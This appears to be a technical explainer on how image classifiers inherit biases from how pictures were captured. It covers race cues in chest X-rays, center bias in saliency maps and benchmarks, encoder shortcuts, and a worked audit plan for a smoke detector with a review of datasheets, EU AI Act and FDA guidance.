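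This can happen even if a model doesn't use race. Suppose a model misses 10 percent of ill patients in bedside views and 30 percent in standing views. In group A, 60 percent of the ill patients have bedside views, and in group B, 40 percent do. The model misses 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 percent of the ill patients in group A and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 percent in group B. If the developers choose a separate threshold for each view so that the model misses 20 percent in both, the difference between the groups disappears. This also causes more false alarms in standing views and more missed patients in bedside views.

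Lotter adjusted for the settings and found that the errors changed, which is better evidence than a correlation between settings and race. The result indicates that the settings contribute to missed diagnoses, but it doesn't show that they explain all of the difference between groups or everything that lets a model recognize race.

*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race recognition largely to cues that aren't biological. The method describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers applied it to X-rays of White and Asian patients and used a vision transformer that missed disease more often in the Asian patients. These descriptions can suggest which cues to test, but they can't show that the model uses them.

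### Whether diagnostic models use race as a shortcut

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can recognize patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally can't do. The models reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 to 0.99, including on collections from other hospitals. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

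The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave only 0.65. Recognition remained good when they used images from a single machine or hospital, and one-ninth of the picture was usually almost as informative as the whole. They could not identify any feature of the images that explained the result.

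These tests show that none of these factors is enough by itself and that the models don't need differences between machines or hospitals. The tests don't rule out differences in how staff use a machine, because the same machine can take images with different settings. Gichoya and colleagues write that two of the hospitals presumably imaged all patients the same way regardless of race, but Lotter's findings give reason to doubt this.

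Gichoya and colleagues trained their models specifically to recognize race, so the results show that the images contain information about race, but not that a model trained to detect disease uses it.

Sutariya and Petersen review evidence that models make limited use of information about race when diagnosing disease. Glocker and colleagues compared a model trained to detect disease in X-rays with one trained only on ImageNet. Both contained about the same amount of information about race, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little. The comparison doesn't rule out that the diagnostic model used race as a shortcut, because it could have used information it already had. In other work, differences in accuracy between racial groups tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and how common each disease was.

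Glocker and colleagues found larger differences in an encoder trained for general use on chest X-rays. In their study of 127,118 X-rays, described in RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), the features related to disease differed significantly between Asian and Black patients and between men and women. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Yang and colleagues concluded that models do seem to use demographic traits as shortcuts. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which models use race and how much, rather than whether they can recognize it.

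Sutariya and Petersen also tested whether removing parts of the image reduces the information about race. They trained a network to detect diseases on about 34,000 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. In one version they cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs, and in another they masked everything outside the lungs and a margin around them. They then froze each network, trained a classifier to predict race from its representation, and tested it on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. The table gives the AUCs:

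| Images | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Even with whole images, race recognition was far below the 0.91 to 0.99 that Gichoya and colleagues reached. A network trained to detect disease evidently doesn't keep most of the race information that a network trained to recognize race can find. Sutariya and Petersen also removed side views and used only one image per patient, which may have lowered the figures.

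Cropping reduced race recognition on CheXpert and barely affected disease detection. Masking reduced race recognition more but made disease detection noticeably worse at the other hospital. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the risk of racial shortcuts.

However, cropping made no difference to race recognition on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers used CheXpert only for testing, so the lower score there may mean that the race classifier transferred less well to another hospital, not that the representation contained less information. Training a new race classifier on CheXpert would show which explanation is right.

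The effect on diagnosis was similarly mixed. With cropping, the average difference in disease AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR. Race recognition on MIMIC-CXR also didn't change, so the evidence for cropping comes from a single outside hospital.

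## When the audit shares the model's bias

Masking everything outside the lungs is a fairly direct test of whether a network needs the rest of an X-ray, but Sutariya and Petersen had to train a new network to do it. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a network's output, is quicker because it requires no retraining. An auditor also needs test images, which usually come from a standard benchmark. Both the map and the benchmark can have a center bias, and if the model has the same bias, the audit may not reveal it.

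### Center-heavy maps from untrained networks

The simplest saliency map uses gradients. If S is the network's score for a class such as "deer" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map gives that pixel the value

∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter.

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* found that untrained convolutional networks produce center-heavy saliency maps even when the input is random, so neither training nor the picture can be the cause. The paper attributes the bias to zero padding and to the way receptive fields grow from layer to layer. Vision transformers largely lack this bias, probably because attention connects corner patches to as many other patches as it does central ones.

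The row of seven pixels that illustrated zero padding shows how the bias arises. If the score is the sum of the outputs after three layers, the gradients equal the third-layer values from that example, which rise from 13 at the ends to 27 in the middle. The middle pixel therefore affects the score about twice as much as an end pixel, regardless of the pixel values.

In a 7-by-7 image with the equivalent square filter, each pixel's gradient is the product of the values for its row and column. This network has learned nothing and would produce the same gradient map for a blank image. But an auditor who measures how much of the map falls on an object covering the middle nine pixels could conclude that the network responds to the object, because it fills 18 percent of the image and gets 28 percent of the map. If the object moves to a corner, its share of the map drops to 17 percent, because the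 map doesn't change.

An auditor of a trained network can make the same mistake. If the deer is in the middle of the photograph and the saliency map is brightest there, the network may be responding to the deer, or the map may favor the middle of any image. More photographs of centered deer would not distinguish between these explanations.

The paper therefore moves objects into the corner and uses a Center-Shift Index to measure how the map changes. The maps of trained networks shifted partway toward the object, while those of random networks still mostly followed the architecture. Part of a trained network's map reflects the object, but an auditor can't assume the whole map does.

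*¶ILCRO* (2020) describes a similar development during training. Most convolutional networks start out most sensitive to the center and to other places that depend on their design, and they learn to use the periphery when the task requires it. Centered photographs seldom require it, so they may leave the initial preference in place. The final bias would then come partly from the architecture and partly from the data.

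Transformers have a weaker architectural bias, but the photographs can still mislead an auditor. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether each patch belonged to the foreground or the background. A patch's position alone gave substantial information, which the study attributes to photographers centering their subjects. Probes on 25 trained transformers did much better than both this position-only baseline and probes on random features. Without the position-only baseline, an auditor could have mistaken some of the probes' success for knowledge of objects.

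### What the sanity checks rule out

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones. In the second, they trained the network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. A useful map should change substantially in both cases.

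Plain gradient maps passed, as did GradCAM, a popular method that uses the responses of a network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were random, and some resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training.

Some saliency maps changed but still looked right. Adebayo and colleagues randomized a classifier's layers one after another, starting with the last, and made maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. In maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signs of the values had stopped matching the original map almost immediately.

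The proposed explanation is that the picture's own structure dominates the product. The architecture's center bias is a separate source of similarity, since it also appears with random inputs, which contain no bird. Passing the checks doesn't rule out this bias, because a map passes if training changes it enough, even if part of it still comes from the architecture.

### Maps of things the network cannot use

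GradCAM can also mark objects that have no effect on the output. Let Bᵥ be the grid of responses from filter v, and let αᵥ be the gradient of the class score with respect to those responses, averaged over the grid. The map is

max(0, Σᵥ αᵥ Bᵥ).

GradCAM gives each filter one weight for the entire image. Suppose a filter for fur responds with 5 at the top of the image and 5 at the bottom, but later layers use only the top. The gradient is then 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, which averages to 0.5, so GradCAM gives both places 2.5. HiResCAM multiplies each response by its own gradient, so it gives the top 5 and the bottom 0.

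Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a classifier that could not use the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows of pixels. They fixed the relevant weights at zero to block the strip, and the network still classified 66.5 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 percent without the block. Each test image contained two objects of the same class, one of them in the blocked strip.

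To measure how much of a map lay in the strip, they divided the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip by the same quantity for the whole map. A completely even map would score 0.49. GradCAM averaged 0.23 on one test set and 0.22 on the other, although the correct value was zero. HiResCAM scored zero on both. EigenCAM, another method of this type, scored 0.52 and 0.56, so it marked the strip more strongly than an even map would.

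This error can hide a blind spot at the edge of the image. If GradCAM highlights a deer in the corner, an auditor may conclude that the deer affects the network's output, when only an early filter responds to it and later layers don't use that part of the image.

### Difficult test sets with centered subjects

An auditor who distrusts maps can measure accuracy instead, but the result depends on where the objects are in the test images. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a cropping test to measure center bias and found it stronger in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models misclassified, and in ObjectNet, which varies viewpoints and backgrounds, than in ImageNet.

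The test used 36 sizes and nine positions, which gave 324 crops of each picture. The researchers removed redundant crops, then counted for each position how often ResNet-50 was right on at least one of the remaining crops. The center beat the worst position by about 25 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, compared with 1 to 5 points on the other datasets.

The gap on ImageNet could be small even if its subjects are just as centered. Its subjects fill much of the frame, so an off-center crop often still contains a recognizable part. ResNet-50 also got 97 percent of ImageNet's pictures right in at least one version, which leaves little room for differences between positions. The measure responds mainly to subjects that are both centered and small.

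Enlarging each picture and keeping only the center raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from almost zero to 14.6 percent. Some of this gain may come from how the set was made. Its pictures were chosen because models failed on them, so almost any change to the pictures could correct some errors. This is less of a concern for the comparison between crop positions, because it uses many new crops at every position.

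The same kind of zoom raised a vision transformer's score from 9.6 to 24.7 percent, slightly above the 24.1 percent of a transformer trained specifically for robustness. Taesiri and colleagues conclude that models may be making progress on these benchmarks by learning to zoom in on the center rather than to recognize unusual objects. The models are now old, and the finding did not apply to all of them even then. Zooming in on the center did not help CLIP, which already scored 71 percent on ImageNet-A.

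ImageNet-C tests classifiers on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures. It center-crops ImageNet's photographs before adding the damage, and the crop sometimes removes the main object. A classifier's score can therefore show how well it copes with noise in the part that remains, but not near the edges of the original photograph.

### Predicting where people look

Researchers also use "saliency" to mean the parts of a picture that attract people's eyes. They test programs that predict these parts against recorded fixations, the places where viewers' eyes rest. In these tests the center bias comes from the human viewers, who tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a program can score well just by predicting the middle.

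*Quantifying the relative influence of photographer bias and viewing strategy* (Borji, Sihite and Itti, 2011) compared 30 programs that predict where people look in an image, using three datasets. Placing the same blob in the middle of every image predicted people's fixations better than many of the programs did.

The usual measure, AUC, helps explain this. Here it is the share of comparisons in which a fixated point scores higher than a random point in the same picture, with ties counting as half. Suppose 60 percent of fixations fall in a central area that covers a quarter of the picture, and the blob gives this area a score of 1 and everything else 0. The fixated point scores higher when it is central and the random one isn't, which happens 0.60 × 0.75 = 45 percent of the time. Another 45 percent of comparisons are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.45 + 0.45/2, or about 0.68, even though the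 blob uses no information about the picture.

Shuffled AUC replaces the random points with places where people looked in other pictures. In the example, 60 percent of these are also central, and the blob's score falls to 0.50, the same as guessing. But *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) points out that this measure penalizes programs for including the center bias, even though people do look at the center. A program can score higher just by favoring off-center places.

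Borji and colleagues tried using a different set of pictures instead. From about 1,250 images, they chose the 187 with the least centered eye movements. These images averaged 0.61 on their index, where the blob scores 1, compared with 0.76 for the full collection. But when they recorded the eye movements of 30 new viewers, the chosen images scored 0.76, the same as the full collection's earlier score.

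They concluded that viewers' habits matter more than photographer bias, since people still looked at the middle when fewer objects were there. However, some of the increase from 0.61 to 0.76 could be regression to the mean. Images chosen for an unusually low value in one recording tend to score higher in the next, because chance contributed to the first result. A standard dataset scored 0.86 in the same laboratory, so the chosen images were still less centered than usual.

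Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, made the center-only prediction the zero point of their measure. Information gain is the average of

log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_center(x),

where p(x) is the probability that a program gives to a fixated point x, and p_center(x) is the probability based only on where people looked in other pictures of the dataset. A program that gives fixated points twice the baseline's probability gains one bit.

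The choice of measure makes a large difference. UNISAL, an earlier program, had nearly the same AUC on two datasets, 0.865 on CAT2000 and 0.873 on COCO Freeview. But its information gain was 0.71 bits on COCO Freeview and only 0.10 bits on CAT2000, where it did hardly better than a prediction that ignores the picture.

The researchers also measured how well their own program worked on a dataset it had not seen. They gave it fewer than 20 settings that could differ between datasets. These control the strength and shape of the center bias, how widely fixations spread around an object, how much salient objects stand out, and how much weight the program gives to details of different sizes. The figures are averages over five datasets:

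| Training | Information gain (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|
| All five datasets | 1.034 |
| The other four, no separate settings | 0.772 |
| The other four, settings refitted to the fifth | 0.972 |

Refitting closed 76 percent of the gap ((0.972 − 0.772) / (1.034 − 0.772)). About 50 images were nearly enough, and even 5 to 10 worked better than the average settings of the other datasets. The program had evidently learned most of what attracts people's eyes, and much of its loss on a new dataset came from conventions that a few numbers could describe.

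The weights for details of different sizes contributed about as much as center bias to closing the gap, and the balance varied between datasets. Kümmerer and colleagues also suspect that a program trained on all five datasets without separate settings learns to recognize which dataset a picture comes from and adjusts its center bias to match. This would improve its score on new pictures from the same five datasets, but it wouldn't help on a sixth.

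### Flaws inherited from a shared encoder

An audit can also miss a flaw that comes from an encoder made by someone else. Kauffmann and colleagues studied Clever Hans effects, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's cues. They built a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. The classifier's training images combined older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID-19, with a newer GitHub collection of X-rays from both infected and uninfected patients.

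The classifier reached 88.6 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on infected and uninfected patients. The false alarms were all in one group:

| Uninfected patients in the test set | X-rays | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 45 | 0 |
| GitHub | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 10 |

The false alarm rate was 14 percent overall but 40 percent for the GitHub images. There were only 25 GitHub images, so the true rate for them could plausibly be between about 20 and 60 percent.

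To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, which attributes the similarity of two images' representations to pairs of regions. For two X-rays of infected patients, much of the similarity came from written annotations rather than the lungs. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, says PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP. It calls such encoders a "single point of failure" for the systems built on them.

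Combining the data this way could produce false alarms even with a better encoder. A program that called every GitHub image infected and every NIH image healthy would be right about all 70 infected patients and 45 of the 70 uninfected ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 82.1 percent, only 6.5 points below the actual classifier's. The classifier may recognize an image's source partly from text, but the COVID-19 results alone don't show how much of the error came from the encoder.

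The evidence about CLIP itself is stronger because the researchers changed the images and the model and measured the effect. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a written logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test picture of a truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Removing the filters that responded most to text restored it to 85.0 percent. A center bias in the explanation method can't account for this result, since the logo was in the corner and the accuracy changed as the explanation predicted.

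A shared encoder can also weaken an audit that uses a second model to check the first. Suppose a hospital has two classifiers that each miss 10 percent of ill patients. If their errors are independent, both will miss only about 1 percent of ill patients. If they use the same encoder and it causes all their errors, they could both miss the same 10 percent, and the second classifier would catch none of the patients the first missed.

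## How to audit a model for inherited capture conventions

To find a convention that a model has inherited, an auditor needs images that break it, and enough of them to measure the effect.

Suppose a company sells a smoke detector that checks pictures from fixed warehouse cameras and raises an alarm when it finds smoke. The company trained a classifier on top of another developer's frozen CLIP encoder, using 10,000 pictures of smoke, mostly from news sites, and 10,000 pictures without smoke, mostly from warehouse cameras. Its test set has another 1,000 smoke pictures from the same sources. The detector finds the smoke in 90 percent of the 900 pictures where it is near the center, but in only 60 percent of the 100 where it is near the edge.

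The company reports the average, 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 percent. In a warehouse where half the smoke appears near the edge, the same detector would find 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 percent. Such sites are likely, because nobody turns a fixed camera toward the smoke. Zheng and colleagues also use a fire detector as an example and point out that the center is only a small part of the image. If "center" means the middle 60 percent of the width and height, it covers 36 percent of the image, and the detector would find only 71 percent of smoke that was equally likely to appear anywhere.

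An auditor who knows only the 87 percent figure can take seven steps:

| Step | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| 1. List conventions from documentation and metadata | The data may contain the convention |
| 2. Measure their association with the labels | The model could use the convention as a shortcut |
| 3. Probe the representation | The encoder retains the information |
| 4. Change one property of the test images | The model's answers depend on that property |
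| 5. Photograph matched pairs | The effect also occurs in real photographs |
| 6. Report results by condition | Users lose this much accuracy, whatever the cause |
| 7. Retrain on altered data | The training data caused the effect |

The early steps take little work and help the auditor decide which properties are worth a more demanding test. Even if one step gives a negative result, the later ones are still needed.

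### Finding conventions in documents and files

The auditor starts by asking how people took, chose and processed the pictures. News photographers pointed their cameras at the smoke, and news sites compressed the photos. The warehouse cameras hung from the ceiling and saved high-quality images.

Files often lack the metadata that would confirm this. Only about 40 million of the roughly two billion images in Re-LAION-2B still had camera metadata when Stojnić and colleagues used the collection. Compression is easier to check, because every JPEG file contains the rounding tables that a program needs to open it. To check the smoke's position, the auditor can draw boxes around it in a few hundred pictures.

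The auditor should also read the code that prepares pictures for the model. CLIP's usual preparation keeps only the largest central square, which covers 56 percent of the width of a 1,920-by-1,080 camera picture, so smoke in the outer fifth on either side would never reach the model. The company's program instead squeezes the whole picture into a square, which rules out cropping as the explanation. Chew and colleagues made a similar check when they tested CLIP on off-center objects, looking at every What'sUp photograph after cropping to confirm that the objects were still visible.

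Next, the auditor measures how strongly each convention is associated with the label. Suppose 8,000 of the smoke pictures are heavily compressed, but only 2,000 of the pictures without smoke are. Cramér's V, the measure of association used for JPEG settings and ImageNet classes, is 0.6. A program that predicted the label from compression alone would be right 80 percent of the time.

This calculation doesn't work for the smoke's position, because in pictures without smoke there is no smoke to locate. The auditor can only record where the smoke appears in the other pictures, and finds it near the center in 90 percent of them. An audit that checked only for associations with the label would flag compression but miss position.

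### Checking what the encoder retains

A linear probe can show whether CLIP's representation encodes an image's compression level. Stojnić and colleagues compared their probes' accuracy with chance, but a network with random weights also preserves some properties of its input. The auditor should therefore train the same probe on several untrained copies of the encoder as a baseline.

Suppose the probe distinguishes heavy from light compression 95 percent of the time with CLIP and 75 percent of the time with the untrained copies, where guessing gives 50 percent. CLIP's training then accounts for 20 of the 45 points above guessing, and the design of the network accounts for the other 25. Because the company froze the encoder, the company's training can't have added this information, so the detector inherited it with the encoder.

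A probe works only for properties that the auditor already suspects and can label. BiLRP doesn't have this limitation. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to examine an encoder for chest X-rays, and they didn't need to know which collection each X-ray came from to find that the encoder relied on written annotations. Such explanations can mislead, so the auditor should test what they suggest by changing the images.

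### Changing one property at a time

Saving a picture again at higher quality doesn't remove the traces of earlier compression, so the auditor has to start with lightly compressed pictures. Suppose the detector raises 6 false alarms on 400 of these pictures, none of which show smoke, and 46 after the auditor compresses them heavily. Heavy compression has raised the false alarm rate from 1.5 to 11.5 percent.

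Heavy compression also removes detail, which might make an empty aisle look hazy. As a control, the auditor blurs the same 400 pictures to remove a similar amount of detail. If the blur causes few new alarms, the detector is probably responding to the regular pattern that JPEG leaves.

To test position, the auditor can cut two windows from one large picture. Suppose the picture is 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, with a small plume of smoke exactly in the middle. A window 1,920 pixels wide that starts 960 pixels from the left has the smoke at its center. A window of the same width that starts 1,820 pixels from the left has the smoke 100 pixels from its left edge. The smoke's pixels are identical in both windows, and only its position and surroundings differ. Suppose the detector finds the smoke in 90 percent of the centered windows and 82 percent of the off-center ones.

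Pasting smoke into other pictures gives the auditor more freedom but produces less realistic images. Smoke is translucent, so a cut-out includes some of its original background. A pasted plume also doesn't dim the lights behind it as real smoke would.

A pasted plume also keeps the look of its source photograph, so the test misses the part of the problem caused by how smoke looks at the edge. Zheng and colleagues' grid experiment suggests this part can be large.

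Results on fully synthetic images can differ greatly from results on photographs, as they did in Chew and colleagues' tests of CLIP. A gap on synthetic images is good evidence that a model uses position, but a small gap doesn't show that the model will do well at the edge of photographs.

### Photographing matched pairs

Matched pairs of real photographs keep most of the control of a synthetic test. The auditor mounts two cameras of the same model side by side and fills part of the warehouse with smoke from a smoke machine. The auditor points one camera at the plume and turns the other so that the plume is near the edge of its picture. The cameras take pictures at the same moment and swap roles halfway through the test, so that any difference between them cancels out.

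Unlike the windows, these pictures include the distortion and dark corners that a lens produces near the edge. Suppose the audit gives the following results, as the percentage of pictures in which the detector finds the smoke:

| Test | Center | Edge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows cut from one picture | 90 | 82 | 8 |
| Matched cameras | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Ordinary test pictures | 90 | 60 | 30 |

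Position and the change of surroundings account for about 8 of the 30 points. The lens and the turned camera's different view account for about 10 more. The other 12 must come from the smoke itself. In ordinary pictures, the frame may cut off part of a plume near the edge, or the plume may be thinner or further away because the photographer was aiming at something else. These figures are rough because the three tests used different plumes.

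### How many pictures each zone needs

The company should report its results by zone, as in the zone evaluation of object detectors, and include false alarms. Otherwise, it could raise the score at the edge just by making the detector more sensitive.

The zones should fit the site. Smoke collects under ceilings, for example, so horizontal strips may show more than rings around the center. Zheng and colleagues define a detector as free of spatial bias only if its scores are even under every possible division of the image. An audit can test only some of those divisions, so it can find a bias but can't prove that there is none.

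If the auditor tests different pictures in each zone, the number needed per zone is

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected accuracies, d is the acceptable margin of error for the gap between them, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For accuracies of 80 and 75 percent and a margin of 5 points,

n = 3.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 530.

With this many pictures, the auditor would typically measure a gap of 5 points, plus or minus 5, which is barely distinguishable from no gap. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size, the auditor needs about 1,090 pictures per zone. Detecting a large gap takes far fewer. The company's existing test set has only 100 pictures in the edge zone, but it already shows a gap of 30 points, plus or minus 10.

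Testing the same plumes in both positions usually reduces the number. Let b be the share of plumes that the detector finds only in the center and c the share that it finds only at the edge. The number of plumes needed is

n = 1.96² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / d².

If b is 10 percent and c is 5 percent, the gap is again 5 points, but the auditor needs only about 230 plumes, or 460 pictures instead of 1,060. Fewer pictures are enough because some plumes are easy to detect in both places and others are hard to detect in both. If the two results for one plume were no more alike than results for different plumes, the auditor would need just as many pictures as before.

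The formulas assume independent pictures, but frames from one video are correlated. With m frames from each fire and a correlation of r between their results, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many pictures. For 20 frames per fire and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 10.5, so the auditor needs about 5,600 frames from 280 fires instead of 530 independent pictures.

Each added condition also increases the number of pictures needed. Position, compression and lighting, with two values each, make eight combinations, which would take more than 4,000 pictures at 530 per combination. The earlier steps help the auditor decide which combinations to test.

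### Retraining to find the cause

None of these tests shows that the company's training photographs caused the gap. To find out, the company can train two versions of its classifier on windows cut from the same smoke pictures. In the first version's windows, the smoke is always near the middle. In the second's, the smoke's position is spread evenly across the window. Both versions use the same plumes, window size and smoke-free pictures. The company should train each version several times with different random starting weights, since results vary from run to run.

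Suppose the evenly trained classifier finds 66 percent of the smoke in ordinary edge pictures, and the classifier trained on centered pictures finds 60 percent. The centered training pictures then caused about 6 points of the gap. Because the encoder stayed frozen, the experiment can't measure how much CLIP's own training contributed. Retraining CLIP is too expensive for most auditors. Substituting another encoder is cheaper, but two encoders usually differ in many ways besides the framing of their training pictures.

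### Auditing without the training data or the weights

A customer who buys the detector may have neither the training data nor the weights. An auditor needs the data to measure associations or retrain the model, and the weights to probe it. Steps 4 to 6 need only the model's outputs. For example, Chew and colleagues' comparison of center and edge used only each CLIP model's scores for four captions.

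Scores are more useful than yes-or-no answers. If moving the smoke lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.60 and the alarm threshold is 0.50, the answer is still yes, but the auditor can see from the score that position matters. If the program outputs only alarms, the auditor can make the smoke fainter in steps and compare the faintest plume the program detects in the center with the faintest it detects at the edge.

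The auditor can also check for hidden cropping by replacing the outermost strip of each picture with gray. If the scores stay exactly the same on a hundred varied pictures, the software is probably discarding that strip.

An online service may change without notice, so the auditor should keep a fixed set of pictures and retest the service with them from time to time. Even an improvement in image quality can harm a model, as the better resizing method harmed Kauffmann and colleagues' inspection model.

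A customer can use tests of this kind to decide where to put the cameras. The tests are much less useful to a developer deciding what to fix, because the same gap could come from the encoder, the classifier or the way the pictures were prepared.

### What datasheets and the law ask for

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes that dataset makers answer a standard set of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses and maintenance. It recommends that they read the questions before collecting any data. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints the questions, one of which is whether a sample is representative of the larger set it comes from, for example in geographic coverage.

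The company could answer this honestly without mentioning framing. Its smoke pictures may well be representative of news photographs, where the subject is centered too. Camera height is somewhat more likely to come up, because somebody had to decide where to mount each camera, but no question covers it specifically.

The answers are also hard to recover later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, left out most of the questions about collection and all of those about processing because the outside experts who were to fill it in were unlikely to know the answers.

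Article 10 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, covers training, validation and testing data. It requires that the data be collected and prepared using suitable practices, and examined for biases that could affect health and safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate.

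Article 10 doesn't mention framing or camera height. A camera's position under a warehouse roof is arguably part of the functional setting, and missed smoke clearly affects safety, so a company that knew about the gap would have to address it. But a company could compare its data across buildings and countries without recording where in the picture the smoke was.

These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The regulation that postponed it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Annex III includes some safety components of critical infrastructure, so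 the Act may cover a smoke detector in a power station but not one in a furniture warehouse.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

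The draft is much more specific about equipment than Article 10. It recommends that companies describe which devices they used to collect their data and under what conditions, including whether patients were standing or resting and whether they were in intensive care. It also recommends reporting results separately for different equipment, such as camera brands. Following it would probably reveal the difference between standing and bedside X-rays.

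The FDA draft also warns about shortcuts. If all the diseased cases come from one instrument, or if photographs of melanoma include a ruler, a model can learn to recognize the instrument or the ruler instead of the disease. This is particularly hard to notice when the validation data have the same flaw, so the draft recommends test data from different clinical sites. For a pre-trained model, companies should name the dataset used to train it, which could help reveal an inherited convention. If they use synthetic data, they should explain how they made the data and why the data are suitable.

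Even so, the draft doesn't list the subject's position in the frame. A company with a skin-lesion app could report results by camera brand and hospital even though nearly every lesion was in the middle of the picture. The draft asks for results by "other relevant confounding factors", but this helps only if someone already suspects that position matters. The draft also requires enough patients for a reliable result in a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. With 50 patients and an accuracy of 80 percent, the margin of error is 11 percentage points.

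All three documents would be more useful here if they also included questions about where the subjects are in the frame and about the camera's height and angle.

### Choosing a remedy

Collecting new data is the best choice when the missing pictures differ in ways that a program can't imitate. For the smoke detector, the window test accounts for only 8 of the 30 points, so moving the smoke in existing pictures would probably leave most of the gap. The company could record plumes with fixed cameras that nobody aims at them. It would also need smoke-free pictures from the same cameras. Otherwise, the new data would create another shortcut, because the model could predict smoke by recognizing the camera.

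Augmentation suits properties that a program can vary realistically and with little computation. Compressing every training picture at a random level would weaken the link between compression and smoke. Camera height is harder to vary because a higher camera shows surfaces that the original picture doesn't contain.

A remedy for one convention can affect others, so the auditor should repeat all the tests afterward. Stojnić and colleagues found helpful side effects when they reduced sensitivity to compression, but they note that in earlier work, reducing one bias made others worse.

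Reweighting makes rare examples count more in training, which works when the data contain enough of them. Zheng and colleagues show that an uneven spread of objects over the image is formally equivalent to an uneven number of examples per class, which developers often correct by reweighting. If 1,000 of the company's 10,000 smoke pictures show smoke near the edge, giving each of them a weight of 9 makes the two groups count equally. If there were only 20, each would need a weight of about 500, and the classifier might memorize them. Giving a weight of 4 to the lightly compressed smoke pictures and the heavily compressed pictures without smoke would also remove the association between compression and the label.

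Supplying a capture setting as an input makes sense when the setting changes what the picture means, provided the developer can measure it accurately and train on a range of values. For example, the smoke detector would benefit from knowing the camera's height and tilt if it also estimated how far away a fire was. Compression level is a bad candidate because it has nothing to do with whether there is smoke in the picture, so supplying it would only make the shortcut easier to learn.

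Restricting use is the quickest remedy, and it suits cases where customers can avoid the weak condition. The FDA draft recommends that labeling list compatible input devices, acceptable ways of acquiring images and known limitations. The company could similarly tell customers to mount cameras so that battery chargers and other likely fire sources are in the middle 60 percent of the picture. Covering a whole wall this way would take about 1.7 times as many cameras. The restriction also works only if installers follow it and nobody moves the chargers later.

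The company could start with the restriction, retrain with random compression, and take new pictures for the edge. It would then need a new test set, because remedies chosen by their results on the old one would look better than they are.
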